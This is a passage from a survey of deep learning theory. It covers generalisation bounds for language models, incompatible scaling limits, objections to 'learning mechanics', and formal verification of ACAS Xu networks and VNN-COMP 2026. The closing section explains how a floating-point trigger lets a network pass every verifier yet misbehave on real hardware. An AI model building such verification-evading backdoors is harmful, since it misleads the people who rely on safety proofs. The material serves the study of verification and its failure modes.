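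where V is the number of possible tokens and s measures how much the loss varies from token to token. For typical values (20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits and 50,000 possible tokens), they estimate that the added terms come to about 1.8 nats, on top of an empirical loss of about 2. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45.

As models grow at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, s and the rounding loss shrink, so the bound becomes tighter. This is some evidence about why large models generalise. But the bound covers only contexts from the training text, so it doesn't apply to a new document.

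*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a bound without changing the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the model's internal signals with a few features from a large dictionary, and bases the bound on how many features the data activate. The bound for GPT-2 Small is barely better than random guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that an ordinary Hoeffding bound for the frozen model would be tighter, but defend theirs because it links generalisation to the model's internal structure.

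Bounds are easier to get when only a small part of the system depends on the new data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and optimised only the prompt for detecting hate speech. They used a language model's probabilities as P, so natural-sounding prompts add a smaller penalty to the bound. "Is this hate speech?" had a penalty of 17.4 nats and a bound of 46.8%. A long, detailed prompt had a lower training error, but its penalty was 83.3 nats and its bound was a vacuous 163%. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers another small component, a classification layer trained on top of models such as Gemma-4-E2B, and describes its bounds as sound and reasonably tight.

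Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give the tightest of these results for a large model in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first, using far fewer adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The bound applies to the second copy, and its complexity penalty depends only on this compressed update. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

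The code must be fixed before the data are drawn, so counting only the update's encoded size is valid only if the original model didn't learn from the same problems in pretraining. This is hard to verify for public datasets like those Zhu and colleagues used.

| Source | What the bound covers | Measured | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues, tightest surrogate | Error of the original MNIST network | 0.50% | 1.79% | 90% |
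| Bazinet and colleagues, tightest surrogate | Error of the original CIFAR-10 network | 5.84% | 17.36% | 90% |
| Madras and colleagues | Error of Gemini 2.0 Flash with one short prompt | 11.2% | 46.8% | 50% |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical values | Loss per token of a rounded, smoothed model in training contexts | about 2 nats | about 3.8 nats | 10.8 nats |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Loss per token of GPT-2 Small, smoothed | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
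| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Loss per token of Gemma-2B, smoothed | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

### What a tight bound certifies

Suppose a bound limits an ACAS Xu network's overall rate of wrong advisories to ε. The errors could all fall in one kind of encounter. If that kind makes up a share q of the distribution, the bound limits its error rate only to ε/q. With ε = 0.63%, the bound would allow an error rate of 6.3% for a kind that makes up a tenth of all encounters, and 100% for a kind that makes up less than 0.63%.

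Developers could instead use a loss that counts only dangerous errors, such as a turn towards the intruder. The bound would then cover the right quantity, but it would still limit only how often those errors occur. If a network makes no dangerous errors in 10,000 random test encounters, the exact calculation limits their rate to about one in 3,300, and proving a much lower rate takes far more encounters.

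A tight bound also fails under distribution shift. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds do not hold when the domain changes, unless labelled examples from the new domain are available. With those examples, the compression term drops out, leaving an ordinary test-set bound.

A collision-avoidance network can itself change the situations it faces, through the feedback loop that Bak and Tran analysed. If developers test the network on encounters recorded while the lookup table was giving the advice, even a very tight bound doesn't cover situations caused by the network's own mistakes.

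## Why have the partial theories not joined into one?

A generalisation bound can cover any training method because its proof does not use how training works. A central flow follows training closely but gives no information about how the network will perform on new inputs. An end-to-end guarantee would need both kinds of result, under assumptions that a single network can satisfy. The table shows what the main theories assume.

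| Theory | Width | Step size | Data | Prediction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | Finite, but as large as necessary | No training | Any continuous target on a compact set | Suitable weights exist | Training may not find them |
| Kernel regime | Tends to infinity, with a fixed training set | Very small | Any distinct inputs | Training error decays exponentially, and a formula gives the final function | Features can't change |
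| Mean-field limit and μP | Tends to infinity | Very small in the mean-field equation, ordinary in μP | Independent draws from one distribution | Features change, and the best learning rate settles | No general formula for the trained network |
| Deep linear networks | Any | Very small | Uncorrelated inputs, and initial weights that suit the task | The network learns the strongest components first | It can compute only linear functions |
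| Central flows | Finite | Ordinary, with the whole dataset at every step | Any fixed training set | The averaged path of the weights | Small batches, and no proof |
| Maximum-margin bias | Linear models, and some deep networks | Small | Classes that the model can separate | The direction in which the weights grow | The approach is very slow |
| Benign overfitting | Linear model with more weights than examples | None, since the theorem is about the smallest exact fit | Mixtures of independent components, with many weak directions | When fitting noise does no harm | Real features don't satisfy the data assumption |
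| Singular learning theory | Fixed, while the dataset grows | None, since it describes a Bayesian posterior | Many independent examples | Which solutions the posterior favours | SGD returns a single network |
| Generalisation bounds | Any | Any | Independent draws from the distribution met in use | An upper limit on the average loss | Often vacuous, or about a simplified network |
| Scaling laws | A range of sizes | Tuned | One kind of natural data | The average loss at a larger scale | Individual inputs |

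### Limits that exclude each other

Some of these assumptions contradict one another. Take one hidden layer of N units and divide its output by Nᵃ. If training moves every unit by an amount Δ in a coordinated way, the output changes by about N × N⁻ᵃ × Δ. For the output to change by about 1, we need

Δ ≈ N^(a−1)

At the start of training, the units' random contributions mostly cancel, so the initial output is about N^(½−a). With a million units and a = ½, each unit moves by about 0.001 and the initial output is about 1, which is the kernel regime. With a = 1, each unit moves by about 1 and the initial output is about 0.001, which is the mean-field limit. With a = ¾, both are about 0.03. But as N grows, the movement shrinks to zero for every a below 1, so intermediate choices also end up with frozen features.

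Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that the same holds for networks of any depth. Every choice of exponents for which training neither diverges nor stands still leads to either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, never a mixture. This rules out some compromises, such as a limit that adds higher-order corrections to the kernel equations. It also means that the network computes the zero function at the start of training in every feature-learning limit. The kernel regime's prediction of how much two runs will differ depends on a random initial function, so it has no counterpart in these limits. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the theorem to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

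Which limit better models a real network depends on the task. Yang and Hu computed both for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word. In the feature-learning limit, the vectors of US cities separated from those of US states, while in the kernel limit the vectors were essentially random. But Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, 2021) found that networks do not always beat their kernel approximations, and that the gap depends heavily on the architecture, the amount of data and the task. Ganguli and Constantinescu (*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, 2026) found that the kernel did at least as well as the network when the target was smooth.

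Learning rate and depth, like width, have incompatible limits. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the stability threshold 2/η goes to infinity, so the edge of stability can't occur in a theory that assumes infinitesimal steps. For very deep networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, Simon and colleagues describe two ways to scale each layer's contribution. Dividing it by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing it by the square root of the depth makes the signal wander randomly. The two choices lead to different solutions even in transformers, and it isn't clear which is more important.

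The order of the limits matters too. In double descent with N features and n examples, the error peaks at N = n. If N goes to infinity while n stays fixed, as in the kernel regime, the model is always past the peak. If n goes to infinity while N stays fixed, as in singular learning theory, the model never reaches the peak.

### A combination that fails

Suppose we try to build an end-to-end guarantee from one theorem for each source of error, and the task is a sparse parity problem. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product xᵢxⱼ of two of them, but the learner doesn't know which two.

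The approximation error is zero, because two ReLU units compute the label exactly:

xᵢxⱼ = ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ) + ReLU(−xᵢ − xⱼ) − 1

We can use the convergence proof from the kernel regime for the optimisation error. It shows that gradient descent drives the training error to zero if the network is wide enough.

The trouble comes with the estimation error. If the output starts at zero, the trained network in the kernel regime is a weighted sum of n functions k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ), one for each training example. These functions depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated, so they behave like 4,950 perpendicular directions. Sums of n fixed functions fill at most n dimensions and can't come close to all of these directions. Averaged over the possible pairs,

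mean squared error ≥ 1 − n/4,950

Always answering 0 gives an error of 1. With 495 examples, the network fits every training label, but its average error on new inputs is at least 0.9.

Thirty examples almost certainly rule out every pair of inputs except the right one, because any given wrong pair matches all 30 labels with a probability of only 2⁻³⁰. But a network can use this information only if its hidden units turn towards the two relevant inputs, which is feature learning.

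Some generalisation theorems do rely on feature learning. *Regularization Matters* (2018) constructs a distribution with d inputs that a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, while the neural tangent kernel needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d². The theorem applies to the network that minimises a regularised loss (the training loss plus a penalty on large weights). A network with small weights can separate the classes by a large margin, and the standard margin bounds then guarantee that it generalises.

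However, we can't use the convergence proof to show that gradient descent reaches such a network. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K to stay above a fixed positive value throughout training, which holds because the weights barely move. Once the hidden units turn towards the relevant inputs, K changes, and the proof no longer guarantees exponential decay. Making the network wider restores the guarantee, but then the units barely turn. The convergence theorem also concerns an exact fit near the initial weights, while the other theorem concerns a minimum of the regularised loss.

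Ordinary training often succeeds anyway. Ganguli and Constantinescu report that a standard two-layer network's test error on sparse parities was four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's.

The approximation theorem can also fail to join up with the others. Take Telgarsky's function, the tent map applied 20 times, and let the label y be 1 where the function is above ½ and −1 where it is below. With the squared loss, the labels affect the gradient for a weight θₖ only through the average of y·∂f/∂θₖ. On each of the 2²⁰ straight pieces, y is 1 on one half and −1 on the other. If ∂f/∂θₖ changes with x at a rate of at most L, the two halves nearly cancel, and adding up the pieces gives

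|E[y ∂f/∂θₖ]| ≤ L / (4 × 2²⁰)

For L = 10, which is plausible near the initial weights, this is about 0.0000024. So gradient descent gets almost no information about the labels, although 40 units can represent the function exactly.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a general theorem of this kind in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Under technical conditions on the inputs and initial weights, gradient descent on a deep network can't learn a function in a reasonable number of steps unless some three-layer network can approximate it at least slightly better than a trivial predictor. Telgarsky's function doesn't meet this requirement. The requirement is weak, so depth may still help a great deal with functions that do meet it.

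Proving that depth helps with such functions is difficult, though. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a known barrier to proving that networks with more than four layers have an advantage on functions that are efficient to compute and not extremely steep. The best-known theorems in favour of great depth therefore concern functions that gradient descent can't learn.

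Theorists can handle all three errors together if they assume more about the data. Simon and colleagues cite results for random Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. In this setting, networks provably find those directions and need fewer examples than kernel methods. Nobody knows which assumption of this kind would fit photographs or text.

### No usable model of natural data

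No learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data (the no-free-lunch theorem), so every theory of generalisation has to assume something about the data. The assumptions that make calculations possible, such as Gaussian inputs or independent components, describe images and language poorly. Simon and colleagues point to regularities that many datasets share, including power-law spectra in images and audio, Zipf's law in text, and hierarchical structure in both. They suspect that networks learn mostly from a small set of statistics, but finding that set is one of their open problems.

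Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, propose compositional sparsity as a single principle. A function is compositionally sparse if we can build it from a few simpler functions that each take only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one value remains, using seven two-input functions. Covering eight inputs with a grid of spacing 0.01 takes about 10¹⁶ cells, but covering the seven two-input functions separately takes only about 70,000. Danhofer and colleagues show that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, and conclude that current learning problems very probably have it too.

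This result is so general that it also covers functions gradient descent can't learn. Telgarsky's function, which applies one simple map 20 times, is one of these, and it is as compositionally sparse as a function can be. So compositional sparsity may explain why small networks exist for practical tasks, but something else must explain why training finds them. Danhofer and colleagues list learnability and optimisation among the open questions.

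For ACAS Xu, developers have the whole target function as the lookup table, but no theory can predict from it which entries a trained network will get wrong. The table is too irregular to put into any of the formulas, so developers can only find out by training a network and comparing its outputs with the table.

### Worst-case bounds and average-case predictions

Some theorists want an upper limit that always holds, and others want an accurate estimate of what usually happens. Adding the two kinds of result together gives neither. Suppose that, before training, an average-case theory predicts a final empirical risk of about 0.01, and a worst-case theorem limits the generalisation gap to 0.20 with 95% confidence. Their sum of 0.21 isn't a guarantee, because nobody has limited how far off the predicted empirical risk may be. It isn't a good prediction either. If the empirical risk is 0.01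 as predicted and the true gap is 0.02, the population risk is 0.03, and 0.21 is seven times the true value.

For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, one approach gives a typical error rate close to zero, while the other gives a uniform bound close to 100%.

Simon and colleagues choose average-case predictions. They describe a shift in the field from a mathematical study of what is possible to an empirical science, and they want theories that experiments can refute. They expect the resulting theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of large networks. The ACAS Xu networks are small, so they may be among the cases where the theory fails.

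### Practice changes faster than proofs

Theory has lagged behind practice. Adam, an adaptive optimiser, dates from 2014, but Yang and Hu's 2020 theorem covered only SGD, and the extension to adaptive optimisers came in 2023. Developers began transferring learning rates with μP in 2022, three years before the first proof that this works, which covers only linear networks. Transformers have also added more dimensions that can grow, each with its own limit to study. Simon and colleagues list the number and size of the attention heads, the length of the context, and the number of "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process each token.

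Deep learning practice may be changing more slowly now. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that methods for training large models have largely converged, which makes the models easier to study. In any case, changing practice can't be the main reason small networks lack guarantees. The ACAS Xu networks use plain ReLU layers, a design older than most of these theorems, and theorists still can't calculate how many advisories would change if developers retrained one of the networks.

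### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is nevertheless taking shape, which they call learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that study motion. They present five lines of evidence: models that theorists can solve exactly, limits that simplify large networks, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and behaviour that many different networks share.

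One of their laws is easy to check on the two-weight network f(x) = abx. With infinitesimal steps, training never changes a² − b². If the weights start at a = 10, b = 0 and the target is ab = 1, they must end at about a = 10.0005, b = 0.1. We can calculate these final weights exactly without following the training path. With ordinary steps, the law holds only approximately, because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the learning rate and r = ab − 1. Similar conservation laws hold for deep linear networks, ReLU units and the attention layers of transformers, and SGD breaks them slightly, in predictable ways.

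A striking example of shared behaviour comes from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Two models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise. This is evidence that the data determine much of what a network learns, at least in some settings. But nearly identical images can still differ in details, and a small difference in scores can matter for a network that issues advisories.

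These partial theories work, but that doesn't show they are merging. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in the weights, and kernel models only in the inputs. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that "no unified framework has emerged" for models that are nonlinear in both, which is the most important case. A solvable model of this kind is the first of their ten open directions, all of which they expect a theory to resolve in the next decade.

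Several of the other directions also concern missing connections between rows of the table. One is how the curvature that the optimiser encounters affects features and generalisation. Another is whether training minimises some precise measure of complexity. A third is whether finite networks approximate infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Many theorists assume that they do, but nobody has proved it, and evidence that finite size brings a benefit of its own would count against it. The remaining directions are to develop a theory of natural data, define features, eliminate hyperparameters, predict scaling exponents, explain what makes an optimiser good, and establish in what sense different networks learn similar representations.

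### Other ways to unify the field

Rival programmes would each build the theory around a different quantity, which in the statistical programme is simplicity. Deep networks can represent almost anything, so on this view they succeed because training favours simple functions and having very many parameters makes optimisation easy. Wilson's soft inductive bias belongs to this programme. Turning the view into a theory requires specifying which kind of simplicity training favours. Candidates include program length, circuit size and weight norm.

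The information-theoretic programme treats learning as compression, measured in bits, of the dataset into the weights or the internal representations. A network should generalise well when this compression succeeds. The description-length bound already shows that a compressible network with a low training loss generalises. A complete theory would also need a proof that gradient descent tends to find compressible networks.

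In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient λ would both measure complexity and explain why training goes through distinct stages. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argued at length about whether this works for SGD. One expects the Bayesian posterior to govern the statistics of SGD to a significant degree. Another doubts that the theory's leading terms matter at realistic dataset sizes. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and their λ differs by 50, but the lower-order terms favour the one with the higher λ by 500. With n training examples, the difference in the leading terms is 50 log n, which exceeds 500 only when n is above about 22,000. If networks already generalise with fewer examples, λ isn't the reason. Both commenters were guessing, and experiments would have to settle the question.

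Simon and colleagues consider all three programmes complementary to their own. They argue that the statistical and information-theoretic programmes still need an account of how training produces the simplicity or compression they rely on. They see singular learning theory as having the same goal as learning mechanics but using different tools.

### Objections from sceptics

*Quick Paper Review*, another LessWrong post, calls the paper by Simon and colleagues a manifesto. The reviewer accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful, and thinks that so far it has mostly explained things people already knew. The reviewer makes an exception for μP, but says its rules could also be found by experiment or from a toy model. Simon and colleagues list more uses, including new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training examples. In the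 Imbue interview, Simon also said that large laboratories used learning-rate transfer a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two sides therefore agree that μP is the best example, but it saves money in training and doesn't make any network safer.

The reviewer's other objection, which matters more for safety, is that learning mechanics offers no prospect of understanding or auditing the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and hope to give that field firmer foundations.

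One commenter on the review argued that deep learning theory is already sophisticated but explains little about the largest models, which suggests that the missing piece is a theory of data. The reviewer replied that generalisation must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Both have a point, since Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels show that generalisation depends on the data, and the polynomial and cosine that fit the same two points show that it depends on the learner. Simon and colleagues also say that theories of both the data and the learner are necessary.

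They answer the other common objections more briefly. Decades of effort have not produced a theory, but deep learning's success is recent and other sciences also took decades. Language models are too complicated to explain from first principles today, but theories of their building blocks are already useful. Even if AI systems soon worked out the theory themselves, people would still need one they could read to oversee those systems. The reviewer found the last answer the weakest.

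In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly relented. After reading more of the mean-field work and Yang's papers, the reviewer saw a tradition that builds on itself and makes predictions that have been confirmed in practice. The reviewer still thinks the field is far from an established theory of why SGD generalises and which features it learns.

### Is a theory of a trained network impossible?

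The draft paper *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that nobody will ever have a tractable theory of a large trained network. Worden compares such a network to a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the multiplier passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases, and any other entry may be wrong. But we have a short theory of how a pocket calculator multiplies, and tests of the calculator confirm that theory. For a network, Worden says, the only theory is a catalogue of billions of weights, and the only way to use it is to run the network.

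It's true that tests alone can't show which untested entries are wrong, but they can put a bound on the average error rate. If the 120 test cases are a random sample of the cases met in use, passing them all shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.5%, however the table was produced.

The number of weights in a network also doesn't rule out a shorter theory. Simon and colleagues cite the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without listing its molecules. But the gas law, like a scaling law, predicts an aggregate, whereas Worden wants to know that certain things will never happen.

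We can guarantee a property of a network by proving it, without a short theory of the network. Worden claims that no deduction can establish a general property of a network across a set of inputs, but *Reluplex* proved such properties for ACAS Xu networks from their weights alone. Worden's paper is about language models and AI agents, which are vastly larger, and for them the claim may hold in practice. The obstacle is then the computation the proof requires, which depends on the network's size and on the property. Worden recommends enclosing the network in a simpler system that can veto its outputs, so that the safety proof is about that system instead.

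## What can be proved about a single trained network?

Formal verification doesn't need a theory of learning. It takes the trained weights as given and treats the network as a formula made of sums, products and ReLUs. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P, a verifier tries to settle one statement:

for all x in X: f(x) satisfies P

A verifier returns "proved", "unknown", or "false" with an input that breaks the property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property given enough time. Testing can find counterexamples, but it can't prove the property, because the input set X usually contains far more inputs than anyone can try.

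### Bounding and splitting

The two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. On the interval X = [−1, 1], y never exceeds 1, so the property y ≤ 1.5 is true.

Interval propagation, the interval arithmetic that gave loose bounds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), puts each ReLU here between 0 and 1, and so their sum between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the answer is "unknown". The method allows for both units being 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

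Splitting X at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so the second unit is 0 and y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and y is again at most 1. So y ≤ 1 on all of X, which is stronger than the property.

The leading verifiers use better bounds, which keep track of how each unit depends on the input. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

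ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. In a deep network, the slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually still have to split.

The general method is branch and bound. The verifier bounds the network's output over a piece of X and discards the piece if the bounds prove the property there. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it stops and reports that input. Otherwise it splits the piece in two, by dividing an input range or by treating a ReLU's "on" and "off" cases separately. Once every ReLU in a piece is fixed on or off, the network is linear there, and linear programming gives an exact answer.

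With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why no method is always fast

*Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical condition such as "a or not b or c", write 1 for true and 0 for false, and build the unit

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

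It outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding the term a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a penalizes values between 0 and 1, because the term is zero only when a is 0 or 1. If y is the sum of all these terms for a list of conditions, then y is above zero for every input between 0 and 1 exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list.

Finding such an assignment is a standard NP-complete problem. A verifier that was always fast would give a fast way to solve it for every list. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

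This describes the worst case, and many practical networks are easier. The Reluplex tool extends the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a candidate solution violate some ReLUs temporarily and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only when it has to, and many never need splitting. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

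### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* used 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Among other properties, it proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. These properties cover whole regions of the input space. *Reluplex* also proved that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advisory.

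The ten original properties have since become a standard benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

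One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so the other 85 proofs depended on branch and bound.

A quarter of the checks failed, but each counterexample is only one input at which a network breaks a property as written, so the failure rate doesn't measure how many of the networks' advisories are dangerous. Violations range from a nuisance, such as an unnecessary turn when the intruder is far away, to a potentially fatal error, such as "clear of conflict" in a close head-on encounter. A developer can judge how serious a counterexample is, then retrain the network or use the lookup table for that region.

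A newer benchmark tests the same family of networks on properties that, judging by its name, require monotonicity, meaning that an output should move in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. The original lookup table may violate these properties too, so training isn't necessarily at fault. Still, a property that seems obvious to an engineer may be false for a network that performs well in simulation.

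The 139 proofs also cover only single advisories, not the feedback loop in which Bak and Tran found an early prototype unsafe. A proof about the loop requires both the network's weights and a model of how the two aircraft move.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

The competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 checks (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

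Almost a third of the checks behind the 94% come from one benchmark, which uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The teams that proposed the benchmarks also chose the checks, and several teams removed those that were too easy. The 94% is therefore not the share of practical safety questions that a verifier can answer. The table gives the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks.

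| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for advisories over regions of the input space | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft, with simulated camera | 203,000 | The output stays close to a simple linear model | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives any change of 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
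| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

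Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 properties undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000. If the allowed change to the input is small enough, most ReLUs can't switch between active and inactive, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. The proposers had reduced the number of layers in the transformers and simplified the normalisation, but the transformers still contained other nonlinear operations, which are harder to bound than ReLUs.

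How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs switch within X, which makes it harder to verify without changing its function. The winner settled all 120 of these checks, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, settled 94.

### Certified accuracy

Most image benchmarks concern local robustness. For each labelled test image, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the correct label to every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. A test image that the network misclassifies counts as a failure.

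Ordinarily trained networks usually have low certified accuracy, partly because they are fragile and partly because their bounds are loose. Certified training includes a bound on the worst loss within ε in the training objective, so gradient descent also makes the network easier to certify. It is an attempt to find the accurate, easily certified networks that Baader and colleagues proved exist. Ladner and colleagues describe the following networks as state of the art. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of test images on which α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit.

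| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Robustness substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues studied had an ordinary accuracy of 94%, compared with 84% for the best certified network in the table. For ε = 8/255, still a slight change, ordinary accuracy drops to 57%.

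The wide network appears less robust than the narrow one at ε = 2/255, but the undecided cases could reverse the order. If all of them are robust, the figures are 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one. Ladner and colleagues therefore call verification time a bottleneck for further progress, because better training is of little use if the proofs take too long to finish.

Certified accuracy is still an average over test images. For a new image, a verifier may be able to prove that small changes won't alter the network's label, but it can't prove that the label is right.

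### Randomised smoothing

Unlike branch and bound, which uses the network's weights, randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common label. The noise in each coordinate of the input is normal with standard deviation σ.

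Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g returns A for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof bounds how much the probabilities can change when the input moves by a distance r. The worst case is an f whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two become equal at r = R, so for any f, A remains the most probable class when r < R.

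For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, and so

R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16

This is the length of the whole change across all pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 gives a total length of 0.43, well within the radius. A VGG-16 input image has 150,528 numbers, and the same change to each gives a total length of 3.04, which is outside the radius. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over such an image would move each number by less than 1/255.

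Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get label A, the radius grows only to 1.91. A larger σ extends it further, but at σ = 0.5 the typical noise on each pixel is already half the range from black to white, and more noise hides more of the picture. Smoothing would be a poor fit for ACAS Xu wherever the right advisory changes within a narrow region, because the noise would mix inputs that need different advisories.

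The guarantee covers g, not the original f, so the deployed system has to do the sampling too.

### From real numbers to a running computer

Verifiers usually prove statements about real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows with simple sums how the two can differ. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

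An attacker can exploit this by adding 1000 × (1 − t) to the score for one advisory, where t = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the extra term is zero and every proof about the network still holds. On single-precision hardware that computes t from left to right, t is 0, so the score goes up by 1,000 and the network never recommends that advisory. Szász and colleagues built networks with more elaborate triggers, which detect the precision or the order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

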